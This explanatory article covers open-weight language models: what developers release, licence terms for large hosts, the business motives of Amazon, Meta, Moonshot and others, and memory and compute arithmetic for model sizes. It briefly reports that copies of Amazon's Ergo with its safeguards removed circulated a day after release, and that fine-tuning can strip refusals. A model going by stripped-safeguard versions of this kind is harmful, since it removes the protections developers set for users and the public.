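# Open-weight language models: how developers decide what to publish, at what size, with what context length and safety tuning

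## What does a developer publish when it releases a model's weights?

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what text it produces. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models only as a service. Users send text to the company's servers, where the weights stay, and get text back. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other developers publish the weights of some of their models on a public website. Amazon has done so since December 2026.

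Amazon released Ergo, a coding model, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) said it did so because customers want the control to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Anyone can download Ergo from Hugging Face, where most developers post their models. The weights come in three levels of numerical precision, and eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the file sizes as 626 GB, 1.17 TB and 2.22 TB. Amazon also published a licence and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. Two free programs for running large models, vLLM and SGLang, supported Ergo from the first day, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) explains that the licence lets people use Ergo commercially, alter it and sell copies, provided that they include the licence with each copy and avoid a list of forbidden uses. Larger firms that host the model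 for others need a separate contract.

Amazon keeps Ergo's training data and training code private, as International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* points out, and the licence forbids using Ergo to reconstruct the data. Amazon also withholds the two datasets it used to measure how well the model had learned. The full safety report was still "upcoming" on launch day. Amazon similarly withheld information about its earlier Nova models. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gave it zero on a question about its five largest sources of licensed data, because it named the New York Times but did not say whether there were others.

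### How the weights come about

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, and a rare word is often several. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including both the text it receives and the text it has written. Ergo's context window holds one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. Business Standard reports that Ergo's maximum output is 128,000 tokens.

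In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the network and adjusts the weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. This lowers the average of −log p(next token | earlier tokens), which is called the loss. Amazon reports that Ergo has a loss of 0.1559 nats per byte on code held out of training (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). This means the model typically gives a probability of about 86% to each successive byte of that code.

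Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions in the same style. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and tasks with scored outcomes to produce a tuned model, which follows instructions but refuses some of them. The version of Ergo on Hugging Face is a tuned model. Amazon attributes Ergo's refusals partly to the choice of pretraining data and partly to later safety training.

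Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Anyone who has the weights can do it, at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining. A hospital might use it to teach a model its record format, but someone else might use it to make the model stop refusing requests.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for any one token, because it is a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a network contains many parallel blocks ("experts") and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Mint reports that Ergo's router picks eight out of 256, and that one further expert handles every token. This saves computation but not much memory, since the next token may need different experts.

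Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Ergo's largest version uses 16 bits per weight and its smallest about four, at some risk to accuracy. Packing weights together can also make the listed parameter count too low. Amazon's Hugging Face page for the four-bit version lists 598 billion parameters, most likely because the site counts each packed pair of weights as one.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It can also be done through a paid service, but anyone who has the weights can generate as much output as their hardware allows and record the probabilities for each token as well as the text. Developers differ on whether to permit distillation. KIberblick found no rule about it in Ergo's licence, while Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's output to improve other language models.

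### Degrees of release

Between a service and a complete release there are several intermediate positions.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service only | Replies from the developer's computers or a licensed host's | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Restricted download | Weights, for applicants whom the developer approves | LLaMA (February 2023) |
| Open weights, custom licence | Weights, on terms the developer wrote itself | Llama 2, Ergo |
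| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights, under a standard software licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 | OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025) |
| Full release | Weights, training data and code | Ai2's OLMo |

The table combines three separate questions: who may have the weights, what they may do with them, and how much else they get. Its rows therefore don't form a single scale of openness. A developer can release a model under a permissive licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices, while disclosing almost nothing about how the model was trained. The licence matters most to someone building a product, but the missing training data matter more to someone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does.

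### Open weights and open source

Companies often call open-weight models "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer need not release the data itself, because the law bars developers from sharing some kinds, such as medical records. Some open-source veterans thought this conceded too much.

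Ergo does not meet the definition of open-source AI because its licence restricts what people may use it for, and because Amazon supplies neither the training code nor the required account of the data. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a standard Apache licence and fails only because OpenAI does not supply the required materials. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, an article by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), reports that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey have an OSI-approved licence, but warns that such a licence does not make a model open-source AI.

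In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that releasing weights alone closes off lines of research. Without the training data, outside researchers can't trace a model's cultural assumptions to the text it learned from, or audit how fairly that text represents different groups. They can only probe the finished system and guess. Landay calls releasing only the weights "open distribution." The institute prefers the standard set by the top class of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades releases by how many of their components are public. As Stanford HAI describes it, that class requires code, tooling and either the training data or a documented account that outsiders can audit.

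OLMo comes close to what Landay wants. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published the first OLMo in February 2024 with its weights, its training corpus of about three trillion tokens, the training and evaluation code, and hundreds of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Researchers who see OLMo produce a suspicious sentence can search the corpus for it and, if they have enough computing power, can retrain the model without a category of documents and compare the results. Researchers can do neither with Ergo. But the largest model in the OLMo 3 family of November 2025 has 32 billion parameters, about a thirty-fifth of Ergo's total, so the models that outsiders can study most thoroughly are much smaller than the leading open-weight models.

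### What changes at download

While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, filter requests and replies, fix a fault for every user by replacing one copy, and switch the model off. These powers over a downloaded copy pass to whoever holds it. Amazon's launch text, which eTeknix reprints, makes customers who self-host or fine-tune Ergo responsible for evaluating and safeguarding their deployments. KIberblick reported on 2 December, one day after the release, that versions with the safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face. The licence forbids this, but Amazon can enforce it only against people it can find and is willing to sue.

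Stanford HAI recounts that a US Commerce Department order earlier in 2026 forced Anthropic to take its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 fully offline. A similar order against Ergo could make Amazon and Hugging Face delete their copies, but it could not remove the copies on other people's disks.

Developers lose more control over some models than others. Ergo's smallest version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre processors, so many users will rent access from a hosting company, which can be found and can install a correction or drop the model. People can run a model that fits on a laptop without such a company. Hosting companies also don't always use the control they have. Amazon says it stores no prompts or outputs when customers run Ergo through Bedrock, its cloud service, so it has few records to check for past misuse. A developer can always publish a corrected version,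 which most new users will probably choose, but it cannot make anyone give up the original weights.

A developer can offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later, but it cannot take the weights back once they are published. Waiting therefore has some value when the dangers are unclear, at least as long as nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

### GPT-2, LLaMA and Llama 2

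OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in stages in 2019. In February it announced the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. It said it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, meant to give itself and others time to study the risks. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. By then, it said, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it hoped the full release would help researchers building detectors for machine-written text.

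Opinions on the experiment have differed since. The absence of misuse may mean that the caution worked, or that a model that became incoherent after a few paragraphs posed little danger. The delay was also only partly effective, because in August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published their own replication of the full-size model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. In 2020 OpenAI offered the model's successor, GPT-3, only as a service. The gpt-oss models of August 2025 were OpenAI's first open-weight releases in more than five years, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time* noted.

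In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of four LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, for non-commercial research. It decided case by case which academics, public bodies and laboratories could download them. Meta wanted researchers without large computing budgets to be able to study such models, and said it vetted applicants to prevent misuse. About a week later, in early March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and from there they spread over a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to some sites that carried copies and continued to approve researchers.

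Outsiders quickly built on the weights. Within weeks of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran a four-bit version of the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook. For less than $600, a Stanford group generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and fine-tuned the same LLaMA on them to produce Alpaca, a passable instruction-following assistant. The group did not depend on the leak, but anyone with a leaked copy could repeat its method.

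In July 2023 Meta dropped the vetting and published Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, both as base models and as models tuned for conversation, free for research and most commercial use. Meta argued that wide access would let many more people stress-test the models and find problems for developers to fix, and that open release, "when done safely", would be a net benefit to society. It held back a version with 34 billion parameters because it had not had time to red-team it sufficiently, which means having testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

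Meta called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative objected within days because the licence barred some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

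## Why do companies publish some models and keep others closed?

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), said of publishing weights, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." He was speaking to analysts at Amazon's cloud conference in December 2025. Garman thought open-weight models were costly to develop and often had no obvious way of paying for themselves, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from a software-industry analyst firm that counts Amazon among its customers. Amazon nonetheless released Ergo's weights for free at the same conference a year later.

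Developers earn nothing directly when someone downloads a model. Companies that publish large models expect the release to make money in other ways. They rarely explain it in financial terms, so most accounts of their motives come from analysts.

### Amazon and Nvidia: selling the computing

Amazon said it published Ergo because customers want control over their models. Peter DeSantis, who leads the company's work on artificial general intelligence, gave CNBC another reason. He said AWS customers want American open-weight models because they are unsure about the security of foreign ones, future regulation, and whether they will keep their access (reported in Anews, *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip*, 2026).

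The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) infers that Amazon gains from publishing Ergo's weights when customers then choose AWS to host the model. Customers who run Ergo on their own machines pay Amazon nothing, but few have machines large enough. AWS charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. It runs Ergo on Trainium3, a chip Amazon designed, at more than 400 tokens a second, and a preview service that adds a companion chip reaches 2,200. Customers who only download the weights don't get that speed.

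Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came close to confirming that chips were part of the motive. Within half an hour of Ergo's launch, he was promoting the model on X and complaining that people underestimate Amazon's chip business, International Business Times reports. That business passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but the figure includes general-purpose processors and networking hardware, so it is a poor measure of AI chip sales. Amazon plans to sell Trainium to outside customers from late 2027, and a popular model that runs fast on Trainium would help advertise it.

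Hosting fees can't be the whole explanation, because AWS already hosts open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which Amazon did not pay to train. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester, who points out that Amazon often builds its own version of services it sells for others, and that Ergo gives it a non-Chinese model to offer. If the US government restricts Chinese models, AWS will still have a large open-weight model in its catalogue. A closed Ergo would also have given AWS a non-Chinese model, but publishing the weights probably adds customers who won't build on a model unless they can take it elsewhere.

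Nvidia has a simpler reason to publish models. It sells processors to most of the companies that host them, so a popular open-weight model can raise its sales whoever runs it. RedMonk infers that hardware profits pay for Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. Nvidia's licensing fits this motive, since its Open Model Agreement lets people distribute modified models on their own terms if they pass on a notice and meet the agreement's other conditions.

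### Meta: pressure on rivals' prices

Once a developer publishes a model's weights and lets others sell access to it, any firm with servers can enter the market. Competition among these firms pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes. A company that sells a closed model of similar quality then has trouble charging much more. Meta earns its money from advertising, so for years it could push down the price of AI at little cost to itself.

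That is an inference about Meta's intentions, though Meta has stated part of it publicly. In an open letter of July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would for closed developers. Zuckerberg more often gives a political reason, which CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* summarises as the view that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI.

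The 2024 argument has weakened because Meta now sells access to its models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* covers the launch of Meta's first paid service for developers, which offered Muse Spark 1.1 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, less than comparable models cost. Muse Spark 1.1 is closed, so the clearest recent case of Meta undercutting its rivals involved a model it hadn't published. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, in October 2026, it restricted resale by large hosts. That protects Meta's own sales but reduces the competition that would otherwise lower prices, so the price-war theory explains Meta's decisions about Llama better than its decisions about Muse.

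### Moonshot: more users than computers

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up founded in 2023, kept its first Kimi model closed. According to the technology blog Interconnected, the response was so poor that the company published the weights of later generations. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that Kimi models were cheap and good at coding.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, only Moonshot could serve the model, and demand exceeded its capacity so much that it had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time. Once the weights were out, other companies could serve the customers that Moonshot had too few processors for, as well as those who would never send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers.

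Moonshot earns money from its own paid service and, since K3, from contracts that large hosts must sign. Interconnected thinks these contracts probably give Moonshot a share of the hosts' revenue. Publicity is also valuable to Moonshot because it may soon sell shares to the public. RedMonk lists Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai among the companies that China helps to subsidise through sources such as an $8 billion national AI fund, and it doubts that open-weight start-ups have an established way to cover their costs without such help.

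### What the companies hold back

Alibaba and Meta take much the same approach. Each gives away a small model on standard terms, publishes a much larger one on restrictive terms, and keeps its flagship closed. OpenAI does the same, except that it doesn't publish a larger model on restrictive terms.

| Terms | Alibaba | Meta | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights under Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b |
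| Weights under a restrictive licence | Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion) | Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | – |
| No weights | Qwen4-Max | Muse Wonder | GPT-6 Astra |

Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, about a ninetieth as many as the largest Qwen3.8 model. At four bits per weight it takes up about 14 GB, which fits on a good desktop graphics card. Someone who runs it at home or in an office was unlikely to spend much on Alibaba's cloud anyway. Qwen4-Max is available only as a service, so anyone who wants to use it has to become a customer. Alibaba had done the same with an earlier top Qwen model, and Interconnected interprets that as an attempt to collect revenue and get users accustomed to its platform.

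OpenAI had a particular reason to use the Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss in August 2025, because it let the company reach AWS customers without publishing its flagship model. Microsoft then had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's commercial service on its cloud, but GeekWire explained that the exclusivity did not cover models under Apache 2.0. Any cloud provider could therefore offer gpt-oss, and Amazon was ready to do so immediately. That advantage has since disappeared because AWS now sells OpenAI's closed models too.

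### Lost revenue, distillation or safety?

Companies and commentators give three reasons for keeping flagship models closed: publishing them would reduce revenue, help rivals copy them, or give anyone access to dangerous abilities. Any of these reasons would lead a developer to keep its strongest model closed, so flagships alone can't show which matters most. Older models, licences and release dates are better evidence.

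A desire to protect revenue would explain most of the pattern. The companies that sell the strongest models publish nothing comparable, while Amazon and Moonshot, which are behind, publish models at or near the top of their own ranges. On Amazon's internal software-engineering test, its Ergo model completes 65.4% of tasks, against 80.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 85.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so Amazon could hardly have charged Anthropic's prices for it. Moonshot also tightened its licence as Kimi became popular, which makes sense if it had more revenue to protect. Release dates are weaker evidence for the same explanation. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launching a model, while American ones often take a hundred days or more, if they publish at all. It believes that safety reviews caused the early delays and that commercial motives now cause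 most of them, but it offers no direct evidence, and long testing could equally explain a long delay.

Revenue is a weaker explanation for why companies keep old models closed. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish models that newer ones have replaced, even though the old models presumably earn less each month. A published old model might still take customers from a lab's cheaper current models, so some of the revenue motive remains.

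The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, attributes the withholding of older models partly to fear of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. Keeping the weights private lets a developer cap the volume of use and close suspicious accounts, but it doesn't prevent distillation. US officials accuse Chinese companies of doing it on a large scale through ordinary paid services. The protection is worth a good deal for a flagship but less for the previous generation, at least in programming, because a rival can already download a better model to learn coding from. In Amazon's test, Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (58.6%) both beat GPT-5.5 (55.3%) and Opus 4.8 (40.8%), and they also lead both on the public coding benchmark DeepSWE. Published weights would also reveal something about how a lab designs its models, which may worry the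 labs more than distillation does.

Companies most often cite safety as their public reason for keeping models closed. Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Zuckerberg suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret, yet Meta decided to withhold Muse Wonder. Meta had also kept the original Muse Spark closed for safety reasons before it published an open version.

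Anthropic has given better evidence that its safety concerns are sincere. RedMonk notes the company's commercial interest in opposing open weights, but also recalls that Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the general public, even as a service, because attackers could have used it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic lost sales as a result, so safety does sometimes override revenue, mostly for the few most capable models. Safety can't explain why Alibaba and Meta put revenue limits on weights they have already published, because those limits make law-abiding cloud companies negotiate but don't stop criminals from downloading the weights for free.

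### What the licences ask of large hosts

The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* begins almost word for word like the MIT open-source licence, then adds conditions. Clause 1 requires users to keep the copyright notice and obey the law. Clause 2 covers "Model as a Service", which it defines as giving others access to the model, for generating text or fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. The definition excludes apps that build K3 into particular features and businesses that only relay requests to someone else's host.

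A company that runs such a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. All of their revenue counts toward the threshold, whether or not it came from K3. Without an agreement, a hosting company above the threshold may not use K3 for *any* commercial purpose, including in products unrelated to its hosting service.

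Clause 3 requires any commercial product that uses K3 to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, points out that Moonshot added a nearly identical clause to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025, as the only change. Clause 4 exempts purely internal use from both thresholds. It also exempts anyone who gets K3 through Moonshot or a host that Moonshot has certified, which gives large customers a reason to prefer the hosts that have signed contracts.

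Meta and Amazon later chose the same $20 million threshold. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a company that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $20 million over the past 12 months must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before it sells access to Muse Spark Open or its outputs as a service. Developers may use the model to distil smaller ones, so Meta doesn't seem to fear copying once it has decided to publish. A company must likewise reach an agreement with Amazon before offering Ergo as a service if its group's gross revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, according to The Rundown AI. Amazon also forbids a list of uses, whereas Moonshot asks only that users obey the law.

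These thresholds apply to far more companies than Meta's old limit of 700 million monthly users, which was still in the *Llama 3.2 Community License* and covered only a handful of very large companies. Interconnected calls Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences have no such thresholds. A company of any size may host the model, charge for it, alter it and keep the alterations private. Unlike MIT, Apache 2.0 requires people who distribute a changed version to mark the files they changed. It also grants a licence to the contributors' patents, which ends for anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. DeepSeek uses MIT-style terms, so hosts can sell its models without asking permission. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters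 carry one of these two licences, against 29% of American ones. Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8, which are among the biggest models China has produced, are exceptions.

The restrictive licences may not hold up in court. They rest largely on copyright, and RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, since a training process generates them rather than a human author. A large hosting company will probably sign a contract anyway, because it costs less than a lawsuit with an unpredictable result.

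The contracts also expose Moonshot to the risk of US government intervention. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat simply downloading a model as an exchange of information, which the government has limited power to forbid. But a signed agreement with a Chinese company is an ordinary business transaction, and Interconnected points out that the government can block such transactions in several ways.

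### Releases that developers can't plan around

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model needs to know whether the developer will release a successor. The Manhattan Institute argues that American developers give no such assurance because their releases are voluntary, one-off events, and that this is a main reason people build on Chinese models instead. American releases have been unpredictable. OpenAI left a long gap between GPT-2 and gpt-oss. Meta announced a very large Llama model called Behemoth but never published it, then replaced Llama with a closed model, and then published a version of that closed model.

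The leading American labs are asking Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would let them cooperate against security threats, including distillation, without liability for collusion. The institute proposes that any lab claiming this protection should have to commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. The labs would be legally freer to defend their most valuable models together, and everyone else would get a steady supply of somewhat weaker ones. Hosts would then compete to sell the American models cheaply, as they already do with Chinese ones.

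It is unclear how much the schedule itself would achieve. The institute also says that Chinese models win today "largely on price", and a company that chooses a model for its price may not care much when the next one is due. Labs could also refuse the deal. Anthropic objects to open weights on principle, so it would accept only if it valued the antitrust protection very highly. The evaluations could also disrupt the timetable, because a model that failed would come out late or never, and developers would again have to guess when to expect a release. The institute accepts that its conditions are demanding: a release must be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the lab's best work. It believes that some models meet all three conditions, but admits that the range may be narrow.

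## How do developers choose the sizes they publish?

A developer that wants people to run a model themselves has to consider what machines those people have. The limit is usually memory, because a model runs slowly or not at all unless its weights fit in the fast memory of the chips that do the arithmetic, which are usually GPUs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a single 80 GB GPU as the target for the larger model and any system with 16 GB of memory as the target for the smaller.

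### Fitting the weights into memory

The memory that weights need follows from a short formula:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters. OpenAI stores most of them in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits for each weight plus one eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, an average of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. The formula then gives 62 GB. At the more common 16 bits per weight, the same model would take 234 GB and need at least three such GPUs.

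| Model | Total parameters | Formula at 4.25 bits | Published size | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 11.1 GB | 13.7 GB | 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 62.1 GB | 65.3 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
| Ergo, four-bit version | 1.1 trillion | 584 GB | 626 GB | Four GB300 GPUs |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.49 TB | 1.56 TB | Server with B300 GPUs |

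The published files are always somewhat larger than the formula gives, because developers don't compress every part of a model equally. In gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI compressed only the expert weights, which are 114.7 billion parameters and take up 60.9 GB once compressed. If the remaining 2.1 billion parameters take 16 bits each, they add 4.2 GB, and the total of 65.2 GB almost exactly matches the file size.

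The gap is much wider for gpt-oss-20b, at 24%. Both models use the same vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, and each needs about 1.16 billion parameters to convert tokens into numbers and back. Those parameters are 1% of the larger model but over 5% of the smaller one. Stored at 16 bits, they take up about a sixth of the smaller model's file. Very small models are therefore harder to shrink than their parameter counts suggest.

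Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 files total 1.56 TB, according to Willison. That is about 70 GB more than the formula gives, and roughly 50 billion parameters kept at 16 bits would account for the difference. Dell's portal on Hugging Face lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 GPUs as compatible with the model. The server has eight GPUs with 288 GB each, or 2.3 TB, so the weights fit with about 740 GB to spare. A host needs some of that space for the model's record of earlier tokens, which usually grows with the length of the input.

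Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes the model as able to run on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. The announcement doesn't give a file size or the number of bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, the model's 816 billion parameters would need 1.63 TB, which is too much for the two machines. At eight bits they would need 816 GB, which fits. At 4.25 bits they would need 434 GB, which would fit on one machine with little room for anything else. Meta probably either had a version of around eight bits in mind or wanted the second machine for speed and working memory.

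Quantisation lets a developer offer one model for several kinds of hardware. Mint reports that Ergo's eight-bit version needs eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and its 16-bit version needs 16. But compressing a finished model can reduce its accuracy, so OpenAI and Moonshot applied the four-bit format during the training that follows pretraining, which let the weights adjust to the rounding. Their published benchmark scores are therefore for the same four-bit weights that people download.

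Because hardware comes in fixed sizes, some parameter counts are much more useful than others. If a model is slightly too large for one GPU, its users have to buy a second. In *The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely people use open-weight language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) note that 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were standard sizes for years because they suited popular hardware. At 4.25 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 17 GB and fits on a 24 GB gaming card, while a 70-billion-parameter model takes 37 GB and fits on two.

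Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, from February 2026, includes models with 4, 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the 4B model would take about 2 GB and suit a recent phone, the 35B would take about 19 GB and suit a 24 GB gaming card, the 122B would take about 65 GB and suit an 80 GB GPU, and the 397B would take about 211 GB and suit a single B300. The match may be partly luck, but Alibaba very likely took the hardware into account.

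### Total and active parameters

Ergo, a mixture-of-experts model, keeps 1.1 trillion parameters in memory, but only 55 billion are active for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so Ergo needs roughly 110 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same total size would take up as much memory but need about 2.2 trillion operations per token, because it uses every parameter each time.

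The number of active parameters also limits speed on a small machine. To produce a token, the machine must read each active weight from memory, and for a single user this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Meta gives the Mac Studio's memory speed as 1.2 TB per second. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so at eight bits each, 42 GB must be read per token. If the two computers take turns, each working through its own half of the model, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. A dense model with 816 billion parameters would be limited to about 1.5 tokens a second.

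The calculation is different for a hosting company, because it generates tokens for many users at once. A single token uses only about 3% of Ergo's experts. If the router chose experts at random, 32 users' tokens processed together would use about 64% of them, and a hundred tokens would use about 96%. Real routers choose some experts more often than others, so the true figures are probably lower. With a hundred tokens, the host reads nearly all the weights at each step, but it produces a hundred tokens from that one read. Someone running Ergo alone has to buy the same amount of memory and leaves most of it idle at any moment.

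Very large, sparse models therefore suit hosts better than individuals. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts for each token, which amounts to 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of its total. Moonshot AI says its new design, including this greater sparsity, turns training computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's did. OpenAI meant gpt-oss-20b for ordinary computers, and it uses 17% of its parameters for each token. When memory is scarce, it makes sense to use a larger share of the parameters stored in it.

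### Training a smaller model for longer

Training takes more computation per token than generation because the computer must also work out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, compared with 2N for each token the model later reads or writes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) popularised this approximation. For a mixture of experts, N is the number of active parameters. The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to each other, which becomes substantial for long inputs.

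A developer with a fixed amount of compute for training can use it for more parameters or more text. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They used this ratio to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed an earlier model four times its size. The ratio minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward.

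Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the Chinchilla data in 2024 and fitted this equation for the loss, which is lower for better models:

loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The first term is the error that no model can remove, the second falls as the model gets larger, and the third falls as the model is trained on more text. The equation implies that a model half Chinchilla's size would need about 2.6 times as much text to reach the same loss.

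| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.65 trillion |
| Operations to train | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token in use | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Total after 10 trillion tokens of use | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The smaller model costs 30% more to train than the larger one but half as much to run, so the savings cover the extra training cost after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A million people using 10,000 tokens a day each would reach that total in just over eight months. The smaller model also needs half the memory from the first day.

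This trade has a limit. According to the same equation, no amount of training text would let a 7-billion-parameter model match the 70-billion one, because the smaller model's second term alone is larger than the other's second and third terms combined. The equation describes models trained from scratch on one kind of data, so better data or training with a good teacher model can move the limit.

A company that offers a model only as a service pays for both training and use, so it can minimise the total. When people download the weights, the developer pays for the extra training and the users get the savings in running costs. Many developers have trained their open-weight models heavily even so. Meta trained the smallest LLaMA of 2023 on about 150 tokens per parameter, and said it was aiming for the best performance at a given running cost. Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report (2025) describes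 a corpus of 36 trillion tokens for the whole family. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that comes to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

Developers probably consider running costs when choosing sizes because they want to attract users, who choose a model partly by what it costs them to run. Many developers also host their own models, so they keep some of the savings when a model is cheaper to run.

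A small model takes little compute to train, but a range of them together can take more than the flagship. Qwen3's five smallest models have 28.3 billion parameters in total, and its largest has 22 billion active parameters. If every model was trained on the full corpus, pretraining the five small ones took almost 30% more compute than pretraining the largest.

OpenAI seems to have used less compute to train its small model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, and gpt-oss-20b took a little over a tenth of that. The smaller model has only 30% fewer active parameters, so by the 6ND formula it would have needed about 30% less compute if both models were trained on the same amount of text. Either the smaller model was trained on much less text, or the larger model's training run used GPUs much less efficiently. OpenAI says only that the training data contained "trillions of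 tokens", which isn't precise enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Making small models from large ones

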